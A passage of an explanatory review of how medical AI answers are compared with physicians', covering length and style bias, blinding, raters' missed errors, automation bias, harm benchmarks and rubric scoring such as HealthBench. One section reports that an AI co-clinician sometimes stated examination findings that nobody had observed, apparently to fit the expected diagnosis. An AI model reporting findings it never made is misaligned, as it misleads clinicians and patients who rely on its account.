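2. A second person checks the new version against the original.
3. Some raters compare the model's answer with the physician's original, and others compare it with the rewritten version.
4. The difference between the two win rates estimates the effect of style. Any lead that the model keeps must come from something else, such as content or length.

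The check in step 2 needs to be strict. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) includes a useful checklist, though it was written to test tools that read a language model's internal activity. A rewritten answer must make the same core claim as the original and add no facts. A wrong answer must stay wrong, which matters if the editor is a language model, because it might correct the error. The rewrite also may not add hedges that cast doubt on the answer's correctness. This rule makes it harder to imitate a model that hedges a lot, because a hedge is partly style and partly a medical claim about how certain something is.

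Rewriting can't do much about length. An editor can't turn a physician's 55 words into 130 without adding either content or padding.

Shortening the model's answers avoids that problem, but whoever shortens them decides what is important. If a physician does this well, raters are partly judging that physician's work. In *Editing with AI*, doctors' edits cut the model's drafts from about 356 characters to 264 on average. Doctors who instead had to tell the model what to change found it hard to get shorter answers, and two answers took as many as seven rounds of comments.

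Ben Shitrit and colleagues had their human writers match the models' length and style from the start, which avoided rewriting. The human answers did about as well as the models' overall, but the writers had also researched the cases unusually thoroughly, so the result can't be attributed to style and length alone.

### Estimating the effect of length by regression

Regression keeps every pair and estimates how much length and formatting contribute to raters' choices. *MedArena* does this by adding style to a formula like the reward model's:

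P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅))

Here s is a skill score for the model that wrote the answer. Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each b is the estimated effect of that feature on the choice. The five features are length, headers, lists, bold text and citations.

Before this correction, length seemed to matter, since the answers clinicians preferred had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the answers they rejected. In the full formula, length had almost no effect, while lists and bold text had significant effects. The ranking of the 12 models barely changed, and the scores with and without the correction had a correlation of 0.96. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third.

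Clinicians explained 153 of their 1,571 choices. About a third of these explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. This is consistent with clinicians wanting more information, not just more text.

The estimate for length depends mostly on whether a model does better when it writes more than usual. If a model always writes long answers and clinicians like long answers, the formula includes that advantage in the model's skill score, so the estimate doesn't show that clinicians ignore length.

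When a study compares one model with physicians, nearly all the long answers come from the model, so a regression must estimate how well a long physician-written answer would score from very few examples. Guo and colleagues ran such a regression and found no significant relationship between word count and overall quality for either the system's or the specialists' answers. Longer answers by specialists even scored lower for empathy, by about 0.24 points per 100 words. The researchers report no evidence that length explains the system's lead.

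That conclusion seems fair, but the test was weak because raters hardly agreed about which of the specialists' answers were better. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.045, where 1 would be perfect. When raters agree so little, neither length nor any other feature of the answers can predict the ratings well.

Language models that act as judges seem to respond strongly to length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places better on one set of questions and 3.00 places better in six-turn conversations. Some of this may be because longer answers contain more useful content. Still, researchers who replace physicians with model judges to save money should check for an effect of length.

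### Penalising length in the score

A length penalty subtracts something from an answer's score for each extra word, or each time the length doubles. HealthBench Professional also adjusts its scores for length. In a reward model, a simple penalty would be

adjusted r = r − λ × log₂(length),

where λ is the cost of doubling the answer's length.

The choice of λ can decide who wins. On consensus, Med-PaLM 2's r was about 1.8 higher than the physicians', and its median answer was about 1.2 doublings longer. If λ is 0.5, the gap shrinks to about 1.2, and the model would still win about 77% of pairs that aren't ties. If λ is 1.5, the model and the physicians come out about even. (This assumes that every pair has the typical difference in length.)

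We can't determine the right λ from the raters' choices alone, because we can't tell from them how much of the preference for longer answers was deserved. Patients' ratings of length would help. In the weight-loss surgery study, for instance, a penalty that favoured the shortest answers would have favoured those that patients found too short.

A length penalty also treats all words alike, so a warning about when to go to hospital lowers a model's score as much as a repeated point about blood clotting of the same length. Training a model with too strong a penalty may produce shorter answers with the warnings missing. Checking which facts disappear as λ increases would catch this, but it takes a lot of expert time.

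### What happens when raters know the source

The name on an answer can change how people rate it, even when the text is the same. In two experiments with 2,280 participants, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* attributed identical advice to an AI, a human physician, or a physician working with AI. When the label mentioned AI, even alongside a physician, participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

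*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people gave more credence to advice from a nurse than from an AI, but that whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger influence. People found counterintuitive advice less credible whoever it came from, especially when the risks were high. Hiding the source from raters doesn't remove this bias, which is a problem because correct medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive.

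Physicians seem to care less about the label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who are physicians at teaching institutions. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. Adoption is a stricter test than a rating, because a physician may rate advice highly and then ignore it. If labels have so little effect on physicians generally, they are unlikely to explain a lead as large as Med-PaLM 2's over the physician baseline.

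Ben Shitrit and colleagues also found little difference. Physicians first put 25 difficult cases to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing where they came from. The same physicians later rated answers from a model or a human without knowing the source. Median scores in the two stages were similar (p = 0.90), and physicians more resistant to change were no less satisfied.

This is weaker evidence about labels than the randomised study. Only the blinded stage included human answers, so the answers changed along with the label. A bias against AI could have lowered the scores in the unblinded stage while weaker answers lowered them in the blinded stage. A p-value of 0.90 also doesn't show that the two stages were equivalent, particularly with so few cases.

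Blinding may raise a model's scores among lay raters by keeping prejudice against AI from lowering them. A chatbot that wins a blinded study could therefore do worse with the same people once they know which answers it wrote.

### Whether blinding works

Hiding the name does little to blind raters who can recognise the writing. Guo and colleagues asked raters to guess the source of each answer and allowed "not sure" as a response. Raters were right in 697 of 864 cases, wrong in 100 and unsure in 67, so 87.5% of their definite guesses were correct. Five of the six raters were right at least 82% of the time, while the sixth did no better than chance. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the three evaluators recognised 98.6% to 100% of the chatbot's answers.

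Removing obvious clues that a chatbot wrote an answer doesn't remove all of its style and can remove medical content. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, researchers deleted the chatbot's disclaimers and its recommendations to seek professional advice before showing the answers to oncologists and cancer patients. The rest of the chatbot's style remained, and the deleted recommendations were medical content, since telling a patient to call a doctor may be the most important sentence in a reply.

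Length is probably one of the main clues to whether a model or a doctor wrote an answer. The lay people in the study by Shekar and colleagues could barely tell GPT-3's answers from doctors', and the answers they read were nearly equal in length. But they also knew less medicine than the diabetes specialists and may have had little experience of chatbots, so length can't explain the whole difference between the two groups.

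Raters who recognise the source of an answer don't always favour it. The evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* recognised ChatGPT's answers and almost always preferred the physicians', while the diabetes specialists usually recognised the system's answers and rated them higher. Either group could have been biased, but no single bias for or against AI explains both results.

Asking raters to guess the source of an answer takes little effort, and Dennstädt and colleagues also did so for every answer in their study of radiation oncology. The best time to ask is after all the ratings are finished, because raters who expect the question after each answer may look for clues while judging the medicine. Researchers should report each rater's guesses separately, because an average can hide someone like the sixth diabetes specialist, who was effectively blinded when the others were not.

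Comparing scores by guessed source doesn't show whether the guess influenced the score. Most of the diabetes raters tended to give higher scores to answers they believed the system had written. That could be a bias towards AI, but a rater might also have guessed "AI" because the answer seemed too thorough for a busy colleague. Looking only at wrong guesses doesn't solve this problem, because a specialist's answer that is mistaken for the system's is likely to be unusually long or warm.

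A better test assigns the labels at random, so that each rater sees some of the model's answers and some of the physicians' answers under the correct name and others under the wrong one. Researchers can then compare ratings of the same answer under both names to measure the effect of the label, and ratings of different answers under the same name to measure the effect of the text. Some raters won't believe a false label when an answer's style makes its source obvious, so researchers need to ask them at the end who they thought wrote it.

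## Checking preference against correctness and harm

Raters can't mark an answer down for a mistake they miss, called a hidden error. Blinding and corrections for length don't solve this, because a rater who doesn't know that a dose is wrong will also miss it in a short, plain, anonymous answer.

Researchers can measure how many errors raters miss by planting errors in the answers and counting how many the raters catch. They can also avoid relying on raters to notice errors by testing models on cases with an established answer or by tracking patient outcomes when clinicians use a model.

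### How many mistakes physicians notice

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and one caught all four errors.

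Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft without fixing the error. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. These physicians were answering messages in a simulated inbox, so raters whose form asks about errors might check more carefully.

Faulty advice also affects physicians' own decisions. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free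 advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice was probably larger.

Physicians who know the right answer can still be misled by a model's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical sources and cites them, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. The wrong answers they saw were errors CORA itself had made.

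CORA raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians stayed right in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The study did not assign good or bad citations at random, so physicians may have judged that the citations supported the answer because it had already persuaded them.

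The published counts also imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, including 44 in which the physician had been wrong too. The physician's final answer was right in 31 of those 92 decisions (34%). That is close to the upper limit of 35% for each error in the Biro study, although the tasks were very different.

Experience partly protects physicians from wrong AI suggestions, at least when they read images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

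Warnings also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other kinds of language model. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone received faulty advice, so the trial doesn't show how much of the damage from that advice the warnings prevented.

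### What an observed error rate establishes

Suppose that raters read 100 answers, ten of which contain a serious error, and catch four of the ten.

| | Raters flag the answer | Raters pass the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| No serious error | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The researchers see only the bottom row and report an error rate of 4%. If they confirm that the four flagged answers are wrong, they have shown that at least four of the 100 contain a serious error, but not that the other 96 are safe. An answer that the raters passed still has a 6.3% chance of containing a serious error (6/96), compared with 10% before anyone read it.

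The missing number is the catch rate, which is the share of errors that raters notice. Researchers can estimate it by planting errors:

1. Take some answers that a careful panel has found to be sound, and insert one serious error into each.
2. Mix them with the real answers, without telling raters how many there are or where.
3. Divide the number of planted errors that raters catch by the number planted.
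4. Have the panel check every flag on a real answer, and discard false alarms.
5. Divide the confirmed error rate by the catch rate.

If raters catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, and the estimated true rate is 4% / 0.4 = 10%.

This estimate is rough. With 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 55%, which puts the true rate between about 7% and 15%. The observed rate is also uncertain, since four errors in 100 answers are consistent with a long-run rate of about 1% to 10%.

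Checking the flags matters because false alarms are easily mistaken for errors. If researchers skip that step, they need the false-alarm rate f as well as the catch rate c:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (c − f)

If raters wrongly flag 2% of sound answers, the same 4% implies a true rate of only 5.3%. A higher catch rate is also no improvement if false alarms rise with it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), telling a language model to check that clinical texts were complete as well as correct raised its detection of faulty texts from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The model was no better at distinguishing faulty texts from sound ones.

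The correction works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. If the planted errors are crude, and raters catch 60% of them but only 40% of natural ones, the estimate will be 6.7% instead of 10%. Researchers can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes that specialists have found in other answers by the same model. They should also plant few errors, because raters who keep finding them will start to look for more. The Biro study put errors in four of 18 drafts, which is probably a much higher rate than a physician would expect from a good model in 2026.

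Two raters can also give a rough estimate of the total number of errors without any planted ones. Suppose one rater finds four errors and another, working separately, finds five, with two in common. The first rater caught two of the second rater's five, or 40%, so the first rater's four errors are probably about 40% of the total, which would be about ten. But raters tend to miss the same subtle errors, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and this method usually gives too low a total.

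Comparing how often a model and physicians make serious errors requires knowing what share of those errors raters catch in each group's answers. If raters miss the same share in both, the observed rates are too low but their ratio is still right. But if raters catch 40% of errors in a model's polished answers and 80% in physicians' brief ones, observed rates of 4% and 6% correspond to true rates of 10% and 7.5%, so the model would appear safer despite making serious errors more often.

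None of the preference studies described so far reports a catch rate, and neither does the trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. In that trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The researchers found that hallucinations were mostly identified when a cardiologist oversaw the model, which is more encouraging than the Biro result. But the 6.5% figure includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed, so the true rate could be higher.

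### Cases with an established diagnosis

If researchers already know a patient's diagnosis, they can check answers against it instead of relying on raters to spot errors. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians in several experiments of this kind. The final version, published in Science in April 2026, included six experiments and more than 100 physicians.

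In an experiment on 76 real emergency room cases, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67.1% of cases and physicians did so in 55.3%, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a Nature Medicine commentary. Both used the information available at triage, when staff decide how urgently a patient needs care. The difference is nine patients, so chance could account for a good part of it. On written cases, o1 scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians scored 74%.

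The largest gap was in management, or deciding what to do for the patient, where o1 scored 89% and physicians 34%. In an earlier trial of management reasoning, physicians scored nearly the same, 35.7%, but GPT-4 scored only 43.7%. If the two tests were about equally hard, almost all of the gap opened within about two years of model development.

A score of 34% is a share of the available points, so it doesn't mean that physicians mismanage two thirds of their patients. Physicians who write briefly probably lose points for steps they would take but don't mention. The diagnosis results are more convincing, because physicians don't lose credit for stating a diagnosis briefly.

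These results make it less likely that physicians prefer model answers merely for their fluent writing. But o1 worked only from text, after someone else had examined the patient and written down the findings. A correct diagnosis is also weak evidence that the rest of a long-form answer is correct, since the answer could still recommend the wrong dose.

Another risk is that the model read the case during training. Chanda and colleagues guarded against this by writing 998 questions from 893 dermatology case reports, all published after the training cutoff of every model they tested.

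### Errors of omission

The errors that raters miss are often omissions, because nothing on the page points to advice that the writer left out. Language models that check clinical text seem to have similar trouble. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the judge's score for separating faulty texts from sound ones was 0.811 when the fault was a wrong statement and 0.575 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance.

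Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues dealt with this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) by deciding what belonged in an answer before anyone graded one. They took real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford and changed details to protect patients' privacy. The final set had 100 cases in ten specialties.

1. Eight language models suggested both good and bad actions for each case. A physician merged similar suggestions, reducing 17,278 to 4,249.
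2. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, scored every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's scores. A high score means that the benefit outweighs the harm.
3. A language model matched each answer's recommendations to the list.
4. Leaving out an action scored 7 or more counted as an error of omission. Recommending one scored 3 or less counted as an error of commission.
5. The extreme scores, 9 and 1, marked errors that could do severe harm. If the three physicians did not all rate the harm as severe, the researchers lowered it by one grade.

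Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search the literature. Following their advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the search tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system's advice.

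Errors of commission can be hard to spot too. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue treatment after a dangerous reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5's answer was to withhold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead with a slower infusion, three drugs beforehand and checks every 15 minutes. A generalist could easily prefer the second plan because it is detailed and fits her wishes, but guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction this severe.

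The harm rates are based on the assumption that a clinician treats the model's advice as complete. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might well add without a reminder. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the grading was strict, often counting an action as missing when the answer only implied it. On the other hand, because the list of actions was made with the help of models, it may lack an important action that none of the eight models suggested, and then no answer loses points for leaving it out.

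In the same study, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for these cases. Even those who used GPT-5.4 scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. On questions like these, the best models' plans came closer than the physicians' to what specialists would want, so physicians' preference for model answers isn't explained entirely by errors they failed to notice.

Averages hide large differences between questions. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2's scores for harm through omission ranged from 0 on several scenarios to 4, the maximum, on one about reducing the harm from risky behaviour.

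### Where physicians still do better

In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced its AI co-clinician, a research system built on Gemini that answers physicians' questions. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026), in *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*, report that it made no critical errors on 97 of 98 realistic primary care queries. Physicians defined in advance what counted as a critical error or omission for each query, using an adapted version of the NOHARM method. One failure in 98 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5.5%. The test compared the system only with other AI tools.

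The video test did include physicians. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, had ten resident physicians play patients in 20 scenarios. Each scenario specified the true diagnosis and which facts to reveal only if asked. The residents consulted the co-clinician, two other AI systems and one of three primary care physicians, in 120 consultations overall. After each one, they filled in a checklist specific to the case and a general form on the consultation's quality.

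| Case-specific checklist | Primary care physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting warning signs | 87% | 67% |
| Treatment steps | 88% | 69% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% |
| Triage | 92% | 92% |

In a case of depression, the system didn't properly check whether the patient was at risk of self-harm. In a case of unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, it rightly insisted that the patient go to the emergency room but didn't say which tests should follow. It also sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the expected diagnosis. A reader who saw only the written summary couldn't detect this.

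The general form showed much less of this. The co-clinician came fairly close to the physicians on its list of possible diagnoses (73% against 84%) and its management plan (82% against 90%), even though it more often missed warning signs and essential treatment steps. Two residents who played the same case ranked the systems and physicians very similarly on the total checklist score (0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed much less on how clearly the doctor explained things (0.144). The axes in most preference studies look more like the general form.

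Google announced that the co-clinician matched or exceeded the physicians in 68 of 140 areas. Shah and colleagues give a more informative breakdown, in which the physicians did better in 72 areas, the system did better in 19, and the two tied in 49. The residents knew when they were talking to a human, which could have biased the results in the physicians' favor. That bias is less likely to explain the checklist results, because whether someone asked about self-harm is largely a matter of fact.

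The physician Andrew Parsons argues more broadly, in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. The evidence from written cases mostly contradicts this. Besides the o1 result, the commentary's supplement lists a study of text consultations with actors, in which 95% of an AI's first-visit management plans were appropriate and 72% of physicians' were.

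Physicians' remaining advantage in 2026 seems to be mainly in getting facts from a live patient and in making treatment decisions that depend on those facts. That advantage may already be shrinking, since AMIE matched physicians on both examination and management in Google's later video study. The later study used a different system, different cases and different raters, so it doesn't overturn the co-clinician result. The table is weak evidence that physicians still have an advantage in written answers to written questions, which involve no examination.

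### Outcomes in use

The most direct test of harm is what happens to patients. Researchers can randomly assign some clinics or clinicians to use a model and compare their patients' health with that of other patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, using a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups.

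Trials that measure serious harm to patients have to be large because such harm is rare. If 1% of patients suffer serious harm and a model halves that rate, a trial needs about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients raises that number. Developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

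Outcomes also depend on whether clinicians use the model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers three months at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Africa. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations, or 46.8%. The safety evaluation covered 1,469 consultations, about 1.9% of the total. Poor results in a study like this could mean that the advice was bad, that clinicians ignored good advice, or that they rarely asked for any.

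A quicker measure is how much physicians edit a model's drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large patient-portal study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts created extra editing work. But editing has the same weakness as rating, because physicians can correct only the errors they notice.

### When experts disagree

All of these checks are harder when experts disagree about the right answer. For an 80-year-old with atrial fibrillation who often falls, a blood thinner lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding, so two good cardiologists could give different advice. A bad outcome for one patient wouldn't show that either was wrong.

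Wu and colleagues mostly kept such disputes out of their scores. They included a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations. Actions with a middling score of 4 to 6 counted as uncertain and could not produce a harm error. For 95.5% of the actions that experts considered clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three scores fell within a three-point range. Excluding disputes makes the harm figures more trustworthy, but of little use for judging contested decisions.

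SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions described in the supplement to the Nature Medicine commentary, takes account of disagreement among experts by comparing a model's answers with the spread of answers from an expert panel. Each question describes a patient, adds a new piece of information, and asks how much more or less likely a diagnosis or treatment is to be right as a result. Tests of this type usually give full credit for the most common answer and credit other answers in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six experts say "more likely", three say "unchanged" and one says "less likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points.

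This is fairer than treating the majority's view as the truth, but it measures how closely a model's answers match the panel's. A model gets a perfect score if it always gives the most common answer, and it loses points for correct answers that the panel missed. The method therefore can't show that a model is better than the experts.

When experts disagree on a recommendation, raters can still check whether an answer says so, gives the main reasons on each side, and states the risks of stroke and bleeding correctly. Researchers can also plant errors in these answers, for example by changing a risk figure or adding a claim that all guidelines agree. However much medical expertise raters have, it won't tell them which risk the patient considers worse.

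## Scoring answers against written criteria

Raters easily overlook what an answer leaves out, so it helps to decide what a good answer needs before anyone reads one. Physicians do this by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question. They give each criterion points, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. A grader then checks each criterion separately, such as whether the answer says when to call an ambulance, instead of judging which answer is better overall.

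The grader is usually a language model, called a model grader, because a large benchmark requires tens of thousands of grading decisions for every system it tests.

### A worked example

In this invented example, physicians write five criteria for scoring answers to the question "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Answer A says in two plain sentences that the condition raises the risk of stroke and that the reader should ask a doctor about treatment. Answer B is longer and lists the symptoms that need emergency care, but it also says the reader needs no check-up once their heartbeat feels normal.

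| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the condition raises the risk of stroke | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need emergency care | +6 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the risk depends on age and other illnesses | +4 | No | No |
| Uses words that a lay reader will understand | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that no check-up is needed once the heartbeat feels normal | −6 | No | Yes |

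Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the formula that OpenAI's HealthBench Professional uses:

score = points earned / total positive points

The positive points here add up to 20. Answer A earns 7 + 3 = 10 points, or 50%. Answer B earns 7 + 6 + 3 − 6 = 10, also 50%. A benchmark's overall score is the average over all its questions, limited to the range from 0 to 100%.

The tie shows how much the scores depend on the points assigned to each criterion. Answer B could lead someone to skip the appointment at which a doctor would have prescribed a blood thinner, yet it regains the lost points by listing symptoms. If the physicians had set the penalty at 10 points, B would have scored 30%.

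### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages and about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 marks answers against these criteria. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

OpenAI also scored physicians' answers. Physicians who edited answers from September 2024 models could improve them, while physicians who wrote without a model's help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' answers. The o3 model scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024.

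The earlier result is useful evidence about supervision because physicians could still find something to improve in a model's answer, even though they wrote worse answers than the models did. OpenAI cautions that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder version for clinicians' own work. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks in consultation, writing and documentation, and medical research, selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. Physicians wrote answers to the tasks with unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores:

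| Source of the answers | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians gives the model a search of medical literature, among other tools. The lead of 15.3 points over physicians is too large to be chance. The plain model's lead of 4.4 points is less secure. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points for their own system on these 525 tasks. If the errors for physicians and GPT-5.4 are similar and independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, and chance could explain it. (Both answered the same tasks, which probably makes the true error somewhat smaller.)

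The tasks are harder than a clinician's ordinary questions. OpenAI overrepresented the most difficult conversations by a factor of 3.5. If such conversations made up 10% of the original pool, they would make up about 28% of the benchmark. About a third of the tasks also come from red teaming, in which physicians looked for a model's weaknesses. A system that scores 59.0 may therefore earn more than 59% of the points on ordinary questions.

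This selection probably favours physicians in the comparison, since nobody searched for tasks that physicians would find especially hard. It may also favour newer models over older ones, if the newer models no longer have the weaknesses that the red team found.

Rubrics reward longer answers because an extra sentence lowers the score only if it triggers a negative criterion. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts each answer's score for length before averaging, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical models. The model still leads after this adjustment.

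Scores have risen since April. LLM Reference, a directory of models, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026. In November, *InclusionMed* ran each of the 525 tasks eight times per model, using the official scoring procedure with GPT-5.4 as grader, and reported separate results for five kinds of work. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 62.1 and 88.3 on the five kinds, and GPT-6 Astra between 61.4 and 91.2. Each task belongs to exactly one kind, so both models must have scored above 61 overall.

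Among the ten models that did best across *InclusionMed*'s benchmarks, the median score was 69.1 on patient communication but 47.0 on medical calculation. Seven of the ten scored lowest on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, such as asking the user for a missing fact. A rubric that rewards these questions is fairer to physicians, who often ask them, than one that only counts facts.

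### Why physicians' answers fail physicians' criteria

Physicians earn less than half the points on a test that physicians wrote, and *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even lower figure with no model involved in the marking. Its benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Physicians at leading hospitals wrote answers to 285 randomly chosen cases, and other physicians marked them. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria (34%), and the typical answer met nine of its 30.

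These physicians weren't necessarily wrong about anything. Listing what an answer should contain is a different task from writing the answer in one attempt. Someone writing criteria can concentrate on one requirement at a time, consult a guideline and revise the list, while someone writing an answer has to think of everything at once without knowing which points will earn marks.

When the criteria combine several physicians' ideas, each physician's own answer meets a smaller share of them. Suppose that each physician independently thinks of 60% of the points that matter. Three physicians together would list about 94% of them (1 − 0.4³). An answer containing every point that one of them had thought of would meet only about 64% of the combined list (0.60 / 0.936), even though all three would agree with every criterion once they saw it.

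OpenAI also compared the references cited in answers. For 355 examples, three physicians each named the right sources in advance. ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than physicians did in their own answers.

Other explanations are less flattering. The physicians may have written briefly, as they did in the preference studies. Most of the 135 physicians who wrote and marked answers for Zheng and colleagues were residents, who are still in specialist training. Some may have thought a criterion was unnecessary. Researchers could check this by showing each writer the criteria they had missed. A writer who says they should have included a point recognises more than they produced, while one who says they omitted it on purpose disagrees with the rubric.

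If recognition is the main explanation, physicians' low scores don't disqualify them from judging models. Their criteria can also expose faults that models share. In 160 of the 2,500 cases, none of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met ten or more criteria. In one case, a patient had suspected lung inflammation caused by cancer immunotherapy, and every model left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the reaction.

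### Disagreement about whether a criterion is met

Physicians still disagree when a judgement is split into yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians mark the same 82,500 criteria. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well two sets of marks match on the criteria met and on those not met. It is 1 for identical marks and about 0.5 for marks made by coin toss. Agreement between the two groups averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model wrote the answers.

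Many disagreements were about points that an answer implied but didn't state, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients shouldn't take a drug. One physician may count "watch for signs of bleeding" as a warning to seek help, while another wants the words "go to hospital".

GPT-5.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.76, nearly as high as their agreement with one another. But it was stricter, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. A model grader can therefore look as reliable as a physician on a measure of agreement and still give scores about 15 points lower.

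Scores from different graders can't be safely compared. GPT-5.1 graded the 11 models in Zheng and colleagues' study as meeting between 39.6% and 52.1% of criteria, while physicians graded the physicians' answers as meeting 34%. The models' lead would probably be larger if physicians had graded both.

Using the same grader for physicians' and models' answers helps, but the comparison may still not be completely fair. A strict grader gives no credit for unstated points that a colleague would understand, and brief answers leave more unstated, so physicians could lose more points than models. Researchers could measure this effect by having physicians score a sample of both kinds of answer and comparing how far the grader's scores fall below the physicians' scores for each kind.

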